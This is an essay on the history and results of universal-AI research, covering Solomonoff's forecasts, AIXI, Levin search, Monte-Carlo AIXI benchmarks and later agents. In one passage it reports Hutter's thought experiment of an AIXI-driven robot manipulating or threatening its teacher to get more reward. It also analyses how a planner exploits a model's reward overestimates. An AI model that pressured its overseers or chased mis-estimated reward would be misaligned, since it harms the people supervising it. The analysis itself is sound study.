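Solomonoff had already proved his convergence theorem when he estimated dates for AI milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He counted the Dartmouth workshop as milestone A and described six more. He gave most of his estimates as intervals. The last column below converts them to calendar years, starting from the range he thought much more likely for milestone B and taking "a few years" to mean three.

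| Milestone | Achievement | Solomonoff's estimate | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 | 1987–2010 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| E | Problem solving near human level in the fields the machine was designed for | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
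| F | A capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

Solomonoff called milestone B the most critical bottleneck. He complained that too few people were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from the rules of human specialists, was drawing good students away. He thought milestone D required learning, because the meanings of words shift too much with context for anyone to program them by hand. He thought a machine should start with simple sentences and progress to harder ones, as a child does.

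The interval between F and G came from a small model of growth. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as members, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI computers. Solomonoff assumed that

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

The first equation means that money adds machine researchers in proportion to the computing power it buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Human researchers alone had been halving the cost about every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Together the equations give

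dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Here the growth rate increases with the square of c, so c becomes infinite at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". Exponential growth, in which the rate is proportional to c, never reaches infinity. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million in 2025. If people started spending $10 million a year that year, R would be 0.1, and the infinity point would follow about 11 years later, in 2036. Spending ten times as much would shorten the wait to under five years, and spending a tenth as much would lengthen it to about 21.

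He did not take the infinity literally and instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100. He also admitted that, beyond the technologies then in sight, he had only faith in past performance to support his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. His calculation assumes that a machine with human-level ability already exists. It uses nothing from algorithmic information theory, which is relevant only because it might help people build that machine.

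Twenty-one years later, Solomonoff was more confident. At AI@50, the Dartmouth anniversary conference of July 2006, he said that researchers now understood machine learning well enough for AI to start speeding up the improvement of computers. He hesitated to guess exactly when the singularity would come, but he wrote in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that he "would be much surprised if it took as much as 20 years", which would be July 2026.

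### Training a machine on a graded series of problems

Solomonoff's confidence rested partly on a specific plan he had been developing since the early 1980s. The fullest late version is in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, which he finished for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) shortly before his death in 2009.

The machine would start with a general programming language in which every choice of the next symbol was equally likely, which gave every candidate program a probability. To solve a problem, it would use Levin's search method. It would set a time limit T and test every program whose running time was less than T multiplied by its probability. If none worked, it would double T and start again. If the right program has probability p and takes time t to test, the search takes at most 2t/p. After each success, the machine would compress all the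 solutions it had found and use the compressor's predictions as its new probabilities. Pieces of code that had been useful would become more probable, so the search would reach programs built from them sooner.

Solomonoff gave an example of how much experience could help. Suppose a solution takes a time t of one microsecond to test and has a probability p of 10⁻¹⁶. Then t/p is 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If experience halves the length of the solution's code, p rises to 10⁻⁸ and t/p falls to 100 seconds. He guessed that existing compressors could shorten code by a factor of two, perhaps three. He called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem, and a teacher who already knew a solution could calculate it before setting the problem. The lessons would begin with algebraic expressions, move on to equations and calculus, and then introduce English sentences about algebra.

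Solomonoff concluded that his methods for designing lessons, updating the probabilities and measuring progress were "adequate for designing a true AGI". If the machine failed to learn, he thought, either the jumps between problems were too large or the updating method was missing something, and the trainer should fix whichever was at fault. This is sensible engineering advice, but it means that no single failure could count against the plan. He reported no results from a trained system and said he had worked mainly on elementary algebra.

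Solomonoff did not think the incomputability of the universal prior was a serious obstacle. He compared it to the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through many cities. People use approximate solutions without knowing how far they are from the best one, because they can tell which of two routes is shorter. The comparison works for short descriptions of data, whose lengths can always be compared, but less well for forecasts, which can get worse with more computation. His idea of using experience to speed up search has lasted better. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) starts from a similar bound on search time, whose constant can be astronomically large, and credits Solomonoff with the observation that past solutions can reduce it.

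### Optimal problem solvers at IDSIA

Researchers at IDSIA based their optimism on theorems. Schmidhuber and Hutter organised a workshop at the NIPS conference in 2002 and announced a "renaissance" of universal learners and optimal search. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2002) presented a program that reused code from earlier tasks in a Levin-style search. He wrote that it would scale to larger problems "in essentially unbeatable fashion". In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) reasoned that since there was an optimal way to predict, it should be possible to build a machine that kept choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward. He thought researchers had ignored the theory because it seemed to require too much computation, but that versions that could run on real computers were now appearing.

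Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, wrote that one could make a mark in AI either by building something that solved an unsolved problem, by whatever means, or by proving that an algorithm was optimal for an important class of problems. He expected such proofs to matter more and more, because new heuristics soon replace old ones while theorems "are for eternity". He also expected AIXI to serve as a yardstick for scaled-down, practical agents.

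Schmidhuber recognized that an "optimal" algorithm could still be impractical. One of his examples was Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems. It spends part of its time looking for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the program with the best proven bound. It is nearly as fast as the fastest solver, apart from an additive constant that does not depend on the problem instance. Theorists usually ignore such constants, but Schmidhuber pointed out that this one might be huge and that practical applications could not ignore it. He proposed instead a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would increase its expected reward.

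He was less specific about timing. He observed that computers had been getting about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade, and in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) he pointed out that the intervals between notable events in human history had been shrinking exponentially. These observations suggested that a major change was near, but they were not forecasts of when a universal problem solver would work.

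### Hutter's programme

Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* set out the theory at length and included a computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. He later conceded that this version was still intractable. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he wrote that the theory solved all the conceptual problems of AI and left "only" (his quotation marks) computational ones. He compared this with quantum electrodynamics, which is a complete theory of chemistry. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because knowing the equations is not enough to make a new drug.

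The rest of that paper was more cautious. Hutter said that there was still no convincing notion of optimality for AIXI and that it was too early to claim success. Solomonoff's theory had inspired a field of computable approximations, and Hutter expected AIXI to do the same if its properties turned out to be as good. He thought practical programs should aim to approximate AIXI as chess programs approximate minimax, the rule that would play perfectly if a computer could search every line to the end of the game.

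By 2012 a small approximation, Monte-Carlo AIXI, had learned to play simple games, and Hutter's expectations had grown bolder. Most AI research worked from the bottom up by extending existing algorithms, while he started from a formal definition and derived approximations to it. He thought practical intelligent machines might arrive when the two approaches met in the middle. Monte-Carlo AIXI had already learned Pacman, and he wrote that one program that taught itself to play all of the hundreds of other 1980s arcade games would be "sensational". He thought this was feasible for a variant of Monte-Carlo AIXI. After that, he proposed moving on to virtual worlds and software agents for the internet, and finally to selected real-world problems.

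### Legg's result and his dates

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), developed the intelligence measure he had devised with Hutter. It also gave reason to doubt that researchers could derive practical programs from the theoretical ideal. Although Solomonoff induction has a very short definition, Legg proved that any computable predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex. Such predictors exist, but beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving that a particular predictor has this ability. Theory alone may therefore be unable to identify strong predictors.

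Legg nevertheless made the clearest dated forecasts of anyone in the group. In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. The forecast on his blog, which he left unchanged at the end of that year, was a skewed distribution with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028. He relied largely on trends in computing power, so his forecast, like Solomonoff's growth model, did not depend on AIXI. By the end of 2011, Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

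### How a wider circle took up the theory

The first AGI conference, held in 2008, was for researchers who felt that mainstream AI had become too specialised. According to his widow, Solomonoff welcomed it, and Hutter cited the conference series as a sign of justified optimism. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI* (2007), had met Solomonoff at the Dartmouth anniversary. In a passage he reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Ray Solomonoff 1926–2009*, Hall argued that anyone with a machine that could predict what happens next in a described world would be well on the way to an AI.

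The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave Legg an award for his work on the intelligence measure. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky brought Solomonoff induction to a much larger audience, mainly through essays that later appeared on LessWrong, which he started in 2009. These essays used the theory as a standard for human reasoning. In "Occam's Razor" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that Maxwell's equations are a simpler explanation of lightning than Thor. "Thor did it" is a shorter sentence, but a program that simulates the equations would be far shorter than one that simulates an angry god's mind. In 2008 he made a similar argument for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, saying that extra worlds do not lengthen the program, but a rule that makes all but one of them disappear does.

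The argument about Thor seems sound, because a mind takes so much code that the choice of universal machine hardly matters. The quantum argument is weaker. The rival theories share most of their equations, so their programs might differ in length by no more than the few hundred bits that Kolmogorov expected lengths to vary between reasonable machines. Yudkowsky did not write out the programs and compare their lengths. Still, many readers came to believe that correct reasoning has an exact mathematical definition, which a human or a machine can only approximate.

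### The sceptics

Some of the best early objections came from within the AGI community. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the volume for which Schmidhuber wrote *The New AI*. They argued in their introduction that general intelligence would be easy to achieve with infinite computing power, and that the real problem was to achieve it with the resources available. Pei Wang, a founder of the AGI conferences, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI has unlimited computing time, so by this definition it is not an ideal form of intelligence.

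Both objections depend on whether limited resources are a detail to add later or the main subject. Hutter's example of the driving program partly answers them by showing that a definition is worth having however much computing power there is. But a definition need not include a method for working within limited resources. The sceptics had the better case here, because Legg's theorem suggests that most of a working system's complexity has to go into that method.

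Another complaint was that "optimal" is an uninformative description of Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run it, so the word can only mean that it sets an upper limit on how well real methods can do. There are many such limits, and an infallible oracle would do even better while being no more impossible. A limit is informative only if it is reasonably close to what real systems can achieve, and Rathmanner and Hutter did not show in their long defence of universal induction how close theirs was. One could accept this criticism and still think that Kolmogorov complexity was relevant to AI, but suspect that what computers can calculate in a reasonable time would matter more.

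### Four expectations to test

The most distinctive expectation was that researchers would derive useful programs by starting from the theoretical ideal and approximating it. Hutter held this view most firmly and made it the basis of his research programme. Schmidhuber shared it, though he also expected heuristics to keep an important role, and Solomonoff's training plan was a version of it. To confirm it, someone would have to start from the universal prior or AIXI, make approximations, and arrive at a competitive system. A successful system that someone later describes as an approximation of AIXI would be much weaker evidence, because almost any learner fits that description in some sense.

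A second expectation was that compression would serve as both a measure of intelligence and a route to it. In Solomonoff's plan, compressing old solutions makes it feasible to find new ones. In 2006, Hutter launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia, which he hoped would reduce "the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". He argued that the ultimate compressor of an encyclopedia would have to understand its content. He was confident that compression and intelligence were connected, and he also called the contest a promising path towards general AI. However, compression might measure progress well even if competing to compress files produces little progress.

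Hutter and Schmidhuber also expected the result to be an agent that maximises reward. In Hutter's theory, an intelligent system was by definition a reward maximiser. As a thought experiment, he imagined Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO with AIXI for a brain. Its reward would depend on its battery level, the condition of its body and the approval of a teacher, without whom it would run out of power before learning anything useful. Hutter thought the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, and wanted researchers to study such questions before anyone tried the experiment. Solomonoff instead wanted a "Scientist's Assistant" that would solve the problems people gave it, and in 1985 he hoped that very intelligent machines would help society predict the results of its decisions.

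The last expectation concerned when general AI would arrive, and only Solomonoff and Legg gave dates. Solomonoff considered 1995 to 2023 the more likely range for near-human problem solving, and in 2006 he expected the singularity within 20 years. Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Hutter declined to guess, calling the future rate of progress "virtually impossible to predict".

Such dates are weak evidence for the theory, even if they prove correct. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of 95 forecasts, found that people tend to predict that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, and that experts do no better than amateurs. Solomonoff's 2006 forecast of 20 years and Legg's 2011 forecast of 17 both fall within that range. The order of Solomonoff's milestones is a better test of his reasoning. He expected a general theory of problem solving to come first and lead to machines that could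 read English, improve themselves and match human experts.

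## How well did programs built directly on the theory work?

Programs built directly on the theory worked only on small problems. From 2000 onwards, researchers devised several computable versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Some had optimality proofs but would need longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. Monte-Carlo AIXI, the most successful version that a computer could run, learned to play tic-tac-toe and a three-card poker game, and to play Pac-Man passably. In 2026, researchers were still testing a successor on some of the same games.

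### Searching through programs

Levin search, which Levin published in 1973 and Solomonoff later included in his training plan, works only on problems whose solutions a computer can check. In its basic form, it gives each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total computing time. If a program of l bits solves the problem and takes time t to run and check, the search will therefore find the solution within a total time of roughly t · 2ˡ.

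If running and checking the right program takes a microsecond, the search takes about 18 minutes for a 30-bit program and about 36 years for a 50-bit one. For a 60-bit program, which is shorter than eight characters of text, it takes about 36,000 years.

Theorists call Levin search optimal because the factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem instance. Hutter's later variant cuts this factor to less than 5, but adds an unknown amount of time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber wrote that constants above 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe, and that both methods could be viewed as academic exercises. He quoted Levin's joke that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Time-sharing adds little running time when there are few candidates. For example, a programmer who cannot decide between two search strategies can run both in parallel and take at most twice as long as the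 faster one would alone.

Schmidhuber designed his 2002 optimal ordered problem solver to shorten the search by learning from earlier tasks. It permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which can copy and edit the stored code. A candidate program can also redirect the search by changing the probabilities of the instructions that follow it.

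Schmidhuber tested the solver on 60 tasks in a row. In the first 30, it had to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, and it solved these in about 0.3 days on a personal computer. He then gave it the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Within a few days it found a program that solved every version with up to 30 disks. By reusing earlier solutions, it found a piece of code that changed the instruction probabilities and made the search about 1,000 times faster.

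This was a success on a toy problem that suited the method unusually well. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, but a recursive program of a few lines can generate them all. Schmidhuber also chose the first 30 tasks to teach the system about recursion and gave it some instructions designed for the puzzle. Most practical problems don't have such short solutions, or someone who knows which tasks the system should learn first.

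### Computable versions of AIXI

Hutter wanted an agent that took at most time t per action and was at least as intelligent as any other program that fast. In his 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he conceded that such an agent may not exist and settled for one that is slower by a constant factor. He called it AIXItl, after the limits t on computing time and l on program length.

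Hutter first considered keeping the AIXI equation and restricting the mixture to environments with short, fast programs. Given 2ˡ times as much computing time, the resulting agent would outplay any chess program that searched every line of play within the time limit. But he pointed out that such programs play very badly, so this guarantee has no practical value. He therefore designed AIXItl to compare complete agents, whatever methods they use.

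Each candidate agent in AIXItl is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. Before the first round, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to a chosen length. It keeps only the programs of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the estimate is never too high. Without this requirement, a program that printed enormous numbers would always win. In every round, AIXItl runs each remaining program for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

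There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so if each may run for t steps, choosing one action takes about t · 2ˡ steps. For l = 100, 2ˡ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each program may run for a billion steps, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years per action, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only about 13 bytes long, and every extra byte multiplies the time by 256. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible proofs of 1,000 bits, which is about the length of a sentence.

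Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits that has the required proof. But he judged performance by the programs' own estimates, and acknowledged that a program might act well without being able to justify its actions this way. The proof requirement is a serious restriction because programmers rarely have proofs of how well their programs will do in an unknown environment.

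Schmidhuber's speed prior, also from 2002, makes Solomonoff's predictor computable. It penalises slow programs as well as long ones, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses his prior and a variant. The variant's error bound is worse than Solomonoff's by only a logarithmic factor if the data come from a distribution computable in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Schmidhuber's prior has the same guarantee for sequences that a deterministic program generates in polynomial time. However, his prior takes exponential time to compute. The variant takes doubly exponential time, and the paper proves that no polynomial-time method can compute it. Predicting data in this way can therefore take far too long, even when the data are easy to generate.

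Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to reduce the computation such programs need. It rewrites its own code after proving that the change is useful. In his design, the initial software consists of a program that searches for proofs and a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, any available knowledge of the environment, and a goal such as future reward. A rewrite may even replace the proof searcher. *Gödel Machines* calls any rewrite made this way globally optimal, because the proof must also show that continuing to search for an alternative is not worthwhile.

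According to *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. But engineers routinely improve software without proof, by trying a change and measuring the result. A machine that required proof would miss most of these improvements. The optimality theorem is about a design, and it puts no limit on how long the machine might search before its first rewrite.

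### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

In 2006, Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short algorithm can learn to predict almost anything, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

His proof reuses Putnam's diagonal argument. Flipping each of a predictor's outputs gives a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, yet this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the flipped sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n. For example, a predictor with a 10,000-bit program must fail on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits.

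Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n bits is enough. Some number h of the programs of up to n bits print forever, and storing h takes about n bits. After seeing k bits of data, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, which always happens because h of them never stop printing. It then copies the next bit from one that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and they include the one that generates the data. However, the halting problem means that no general method can calculate h.

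Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually stop making mistakes on any sequence that becomes all 0s after some point, however complex its beginning. But Legg proved that some sequences require a complex predictor, and concluded that the predictor's extra complexity must be information it could not learn from the sequence alone.

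The theorem covers all sequences up to a given complexity, including ones designed to make a particular predictor fail. Real data might be much easier to predict, and a short program with enough experience might do it well. Monte-Carlo AIXI was the most thorough test of that possibility.

### How Monte-Carlo AIXI predicts

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009; final version January 2011) presented the first general agent that approximates AIXI directly and can run on an ordinary workstation. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a search over all possible futures. Veness and colleagues replaced the predictor with context tree weighting, a method from 1995, and the search with an adaptation of UCT, a planning algorithm from 2006 that had done well at the board game Go.

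Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the bits just before it. A model that uses only the last bit learns quickly but misses longer patterns, while one that uses the last 20 bits has to gather statistics for about a million contexts. Context tree weighting avoids having to choose one length by averaging over models that use different numbers of preceding bits.

Consider the sequence 010101010, and let the method look back at most one bit. There are then two models. Model A ignores the past, and model B keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Each starts with a weight of 1/2. After a 0s and b 1s, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is

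(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

The first bit serves only as context, which leaves eight bits to predict. Model A uses only the counts, four 0s and four 1s, and gives the eight bits a probability of 0.00107. Model B uses the preceding bit. Since a 1 has followed every 0 and a 0 has followed every 1, it gives the same eight bits a probability of 0.0748, which is 70 times as high. Bayes' rule therefore gives model B 70/71 of the weight. Model B puts the probability that the next bit is a 1 at 0.9 and model A puts it at 0.5, so the combined probability is 0.894.

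If the method can look further back, the models become trees. Each branching point depends on a bit one step further into the past, and each leaf keeps its own counts. Larger trees have smaller prior weights, which is a preference for simplicity like that of the universal prior. With a maximum depth of five bits, there are already 458,330 trees. The algorithm avoids going through them one by one by storing a probability P at each node and calculating

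P(node) = 1/2 × (probability from the node's own counts) + 1/2 × P(left branch) × P(right branch).

The first term corresponds to stopping at this node, and the second to looking one bit further back. At the root, P is exactly the weighted average over all 458,330 trees, yet each new bit requires updating only six nodes.

Veness and colleagues used a separate context tree for each bit of a percept and used the agent's actions as context without predicting them. The computation needed for each update depends on the depth of the trees, not on how long the agent has been running. The agent's rule for choosing actions has the same form as the AIXI equation, except that the mixture contains these tree models instead of all possible programs.

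### How it plans

To find the best plan exactly, an agent would have to consider every possible sequence of actions and percepts. One test problem, a 4 × 4 grid, had four actions and two possible percepts per step, so looking 12 steps ahead would mean considering 8¹², or about 69 billion, sequences. Monte-Carlo AIXI instead samples a few hundred possible futures before each action, or thousands for harder problems.

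Each sample starts from the agent's actual history. The planner tries an action and draws a random percept using the probabilities the context trees have learned so far. It updates the trees as if the percept had really occurred, so that later steps in the sample take it into account, and then tries another action. When the sample reaches a situation that no earlier sample has visited, the planner adds it to a search tree and takes random actions for the remaining steps. Finally, it adds up the rewards, updates the average for each action it tried along the path, and restores the context trees to their original state.

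Within the search tree, the planner chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward + C · √(ln T / Tₐ),

where it scales the average to lie between 0 and 1. T is the number of samples that have passed through this situation, Tₐ is the number that tried action a there, and C controls how much the planner experiments. Suppose C is 1 and the planner has sampled a situation 100 times, trying one action 90 times and the other 10 times. The bonuses are 0.23 and 0.68, so the planner tries the neglected action next unless its average is more than 0.45 lower. With enough samples, the averages approach the values that an exact search would give for the same predictive model.

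AIXI explores whenever the information gained is worth more over its lifetime than the reward it gives up. Monte-Carlo AIXI, an approximation, lost this advantage because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem, and most information takes longer than that to improve rewards. Veness and colleagues therefore made it choose many of its actions at random during training. In noughts and crosses, about 61% of its actions were still random after half a million steps.

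### What it learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and on Pac-Man. After training, they turned off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives the resources the agent needed to play at or near the optimum on the small problems. Each problem has its own reward scale, so scores cannot be compared across problems.

| Problem | Task | Training steps | Time per action | Average reward |
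|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the right cell of four without seeing | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese in a maze where some cells look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | Listen while seated, then stand and open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Find one corner without seeing | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
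| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Some of these problems are harder than their size suggests. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 points per round, which is what Monte-Carlo AIXI scored. A simpler planner, which used the same number of samples but did not build a search tree, scored 0.20. In the extended tiger problem, where the order of actions matters more, the simpler planner lost 0.97 points per step while Monte-Carlo AIXI gained 3.97. On the other six problems, the two planners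 did about equally well.

Kuhn poker is a simple game in which two players use a deck containing only a king, a queen and a jack. Each can bet or pass, so bluffing is possible. The agent's opponent played a game-theoretic equilibrium strategy, against which the best possible average is 1/18 of a chip per round (about 0.056). The agent reached this level after five million steps of training.

Veness and colleagues compared Monte-Carlo AIXI with two other general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. It matched or beat both on every small problem where they could run. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not attempt noughts and crosses because it would have had to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests were so slow that it completed only 50,000 steps in two days. Veness and colleagues adjusted U-Tree's settings for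 each problem, which made the comparison fairer, but they had to write their own version of the program because no public one existed. The results show that Monte-Carlo AIXI was competitive among general learners of its kind, a much lower standard than competing with programs designed for particular games.

### Where it stalled

The most ambitious test was a Pac-Man game with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moved around a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, but saw only 16 bits at each step. These encoded whether there were walls next to it, whether it could see food or ghosts in each direction, roughly how close it was to food it could smell, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall, and 50 when a ghost caught it.

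The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. Its score improved with more training and with more sampled futures. However, it never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

Its short memory and planning horizon probably explain much of this. Each step used 26 bits (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), so the context trees' memory of about 96 bits covered fewer than four steps. The planner searched only four steps ahead. In an empty corridor, the agent therefore had little information in memory and no reward within its planning horizon.

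The arcade games that Hutter hoped to tackle next would have required more than extra memory. A single picture from an Atari 2600 console has 33,600 pixels in up to 128 colours, or about 235,000 bits. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could not realistically cope with image or audio data, and that it would need far too much experience when good predictions required a large tree. They were still optimistic. A prototype that learned which actions to try in its sampled futures did better in the cheese maze, and another ran the search in parallel on four to eight processor cores.

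Veness and colleagues said they had shown for the first time how to build a practical agent from AIXI. They did start from the AIXI equation. They replaced its uncomputable mixture and its exact search, for which the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the equation suggested how to fit the replacements together. But both replacements already existed, and nothing specific to universal computers remained in the finished program. Its guarantees are those of a Bayesian mixture of limited-memory models. The approach produced a good small agent, but it gave little evidence that AIXI was a better starting point than ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning.

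### Later attempts

Later researchers tried to improve the models, remove the computationally intensive planning, or both. Veness and colleagues themselves suggested replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the agent's history, possibly written in formal logic. A suitable question could pick out an important event from hundreds of steps earlier. They pointed out that context tree weighting would stay efficient with such questions, but they did not test the idea in an agent. Someone would also still have to supply good questions.

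Feature reinforcement learning starts from a similar idea. It tries to compress the whole history into a small number of states, so that the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. The agent can then use standard planning or learning methods. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that the theory lacks a guarantee for the complete agent. Hutter proved in 2014 that a suitable compression always exists if one accepts slightly less than optimal behaviour, but the proof does not explain how an agent could learn it. Results about learning the compression do not establish that the agent will act well.

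Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a model of its own behaviour as well as a model of the environment, instead of searching for the best plan. To evaluate an action, it predicts what would happen if it took that action and then carried on as usual, and it chooses the action with the best result. Repeating this step can gradually improve its behaviour. The original proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on assumptions that later work criticised as unjustified. Kim and Lee removed the need for these assumptions by adding occasional random actions, and proved that the agent gets close to optimal in the long run. Their theorem is about an ideal agent, which still needs a Bayesian mixture over environments.

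Their own agent, AIQI, predicts reward directly instead of modelling the environment. For each past action, it adds up the reward received over the next H steps. A Bayesian mixture learns to predict this total from the history and the action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted total, except for a small proportion of actions chosen at random. Because an action's total is only available H steps later, each predictor uses totals at least H steps apart.

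Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can eventually get as close to optimal as one likes, but the theorem's conditions are demanding. Suppose future rewards lose 1% of their value per step, and the agent must end up within 0.1 of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem then requires reward totals over 917 steps, rounded to one of at least 10,000 levels, and at most one random action in 10,000. Each predictor would use only one total in about every 1,300 steps.

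The proof also assumes that the mixture includes the true distribution of the agent's own future rewards. This is hard to arrange, because those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult it, but that no computer can fully implement.

Kim and Lee built a practical version of AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with Monte-Carlo AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it did not have to sample futures. To keep the experiment short, they had limited Monte-Carlo AIXI, for instance by cutting its samples in the grid from 500 to 40. They noted that Monte-Carlo AIXI could still play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.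 The practical version of AIQI therefore learned toy problems faster, but none of these agents had become a generally usable system.

### Why the approach did not scale

The most obvious obstacle was the amount of computation that search required. Levin search and AIXItl become impossible to run before their candidate programs are long enough to do much. Monte-Carlo AIXI avoided searching through programs, but it was limited to short plans and a narrow class of models. The UCT-style planning it used remained useful, since successful deep reinforcement learning systems later combined tree search with neural networks.

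The limited models were probably a greater problem. A context tree keeps separate statistics for each context, so it cannot easily apply what it has learned in one context to a similar one. If two images differ in one of the bits that the tree checks first, the tree keeps all its more detailed statistics for them separate. An agent with such a model needs more experience as its percepts get larger, even if the task stays simple.

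A better predictor would not necessarily have produced a better agent. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses an agent that plans with a learned approximation of a Bayesian mixture. Suppose nobody opened a certain door during training, and the model wrongly predicts a large reward behind it. The mistake does not affect the model's training score, but it makes the planner more likely to open the door. Because a planner searches for high predicted rewards, it tends to find the places where the model overestimates the reward.

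Suwandi also proved that the error in a rare environment can be large even when the average error is small. If the training error is η bits per episode, the extra prediction error in an environment of complexity K can be of the order of η · 2ᴷ, even if the agent acts just as it did in training. With an error of a thousandth of a bit and an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, this is about 1,000, which is too large to be a useful limit for episodes of a few hundred steps. Choosing actions that were rare in training can make the error even larger. These are worst cases, and Suwandi gives better guarantees for agents that seldom enter unfamiliar situations. But these results undermine the assumption that an agent using a close approximation of Solomonoff's predictor would automatically be close to AIXI.

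The programs also began with almost no knowledge. Monte-Carlo AIXI learned each game from scratch and could not use what it had learned in the cheese maze to play Pac-Man. AIXI's definition allows its history to include any amount of earlier data, but the practical agents had no good way to use text, images or records of people's games.

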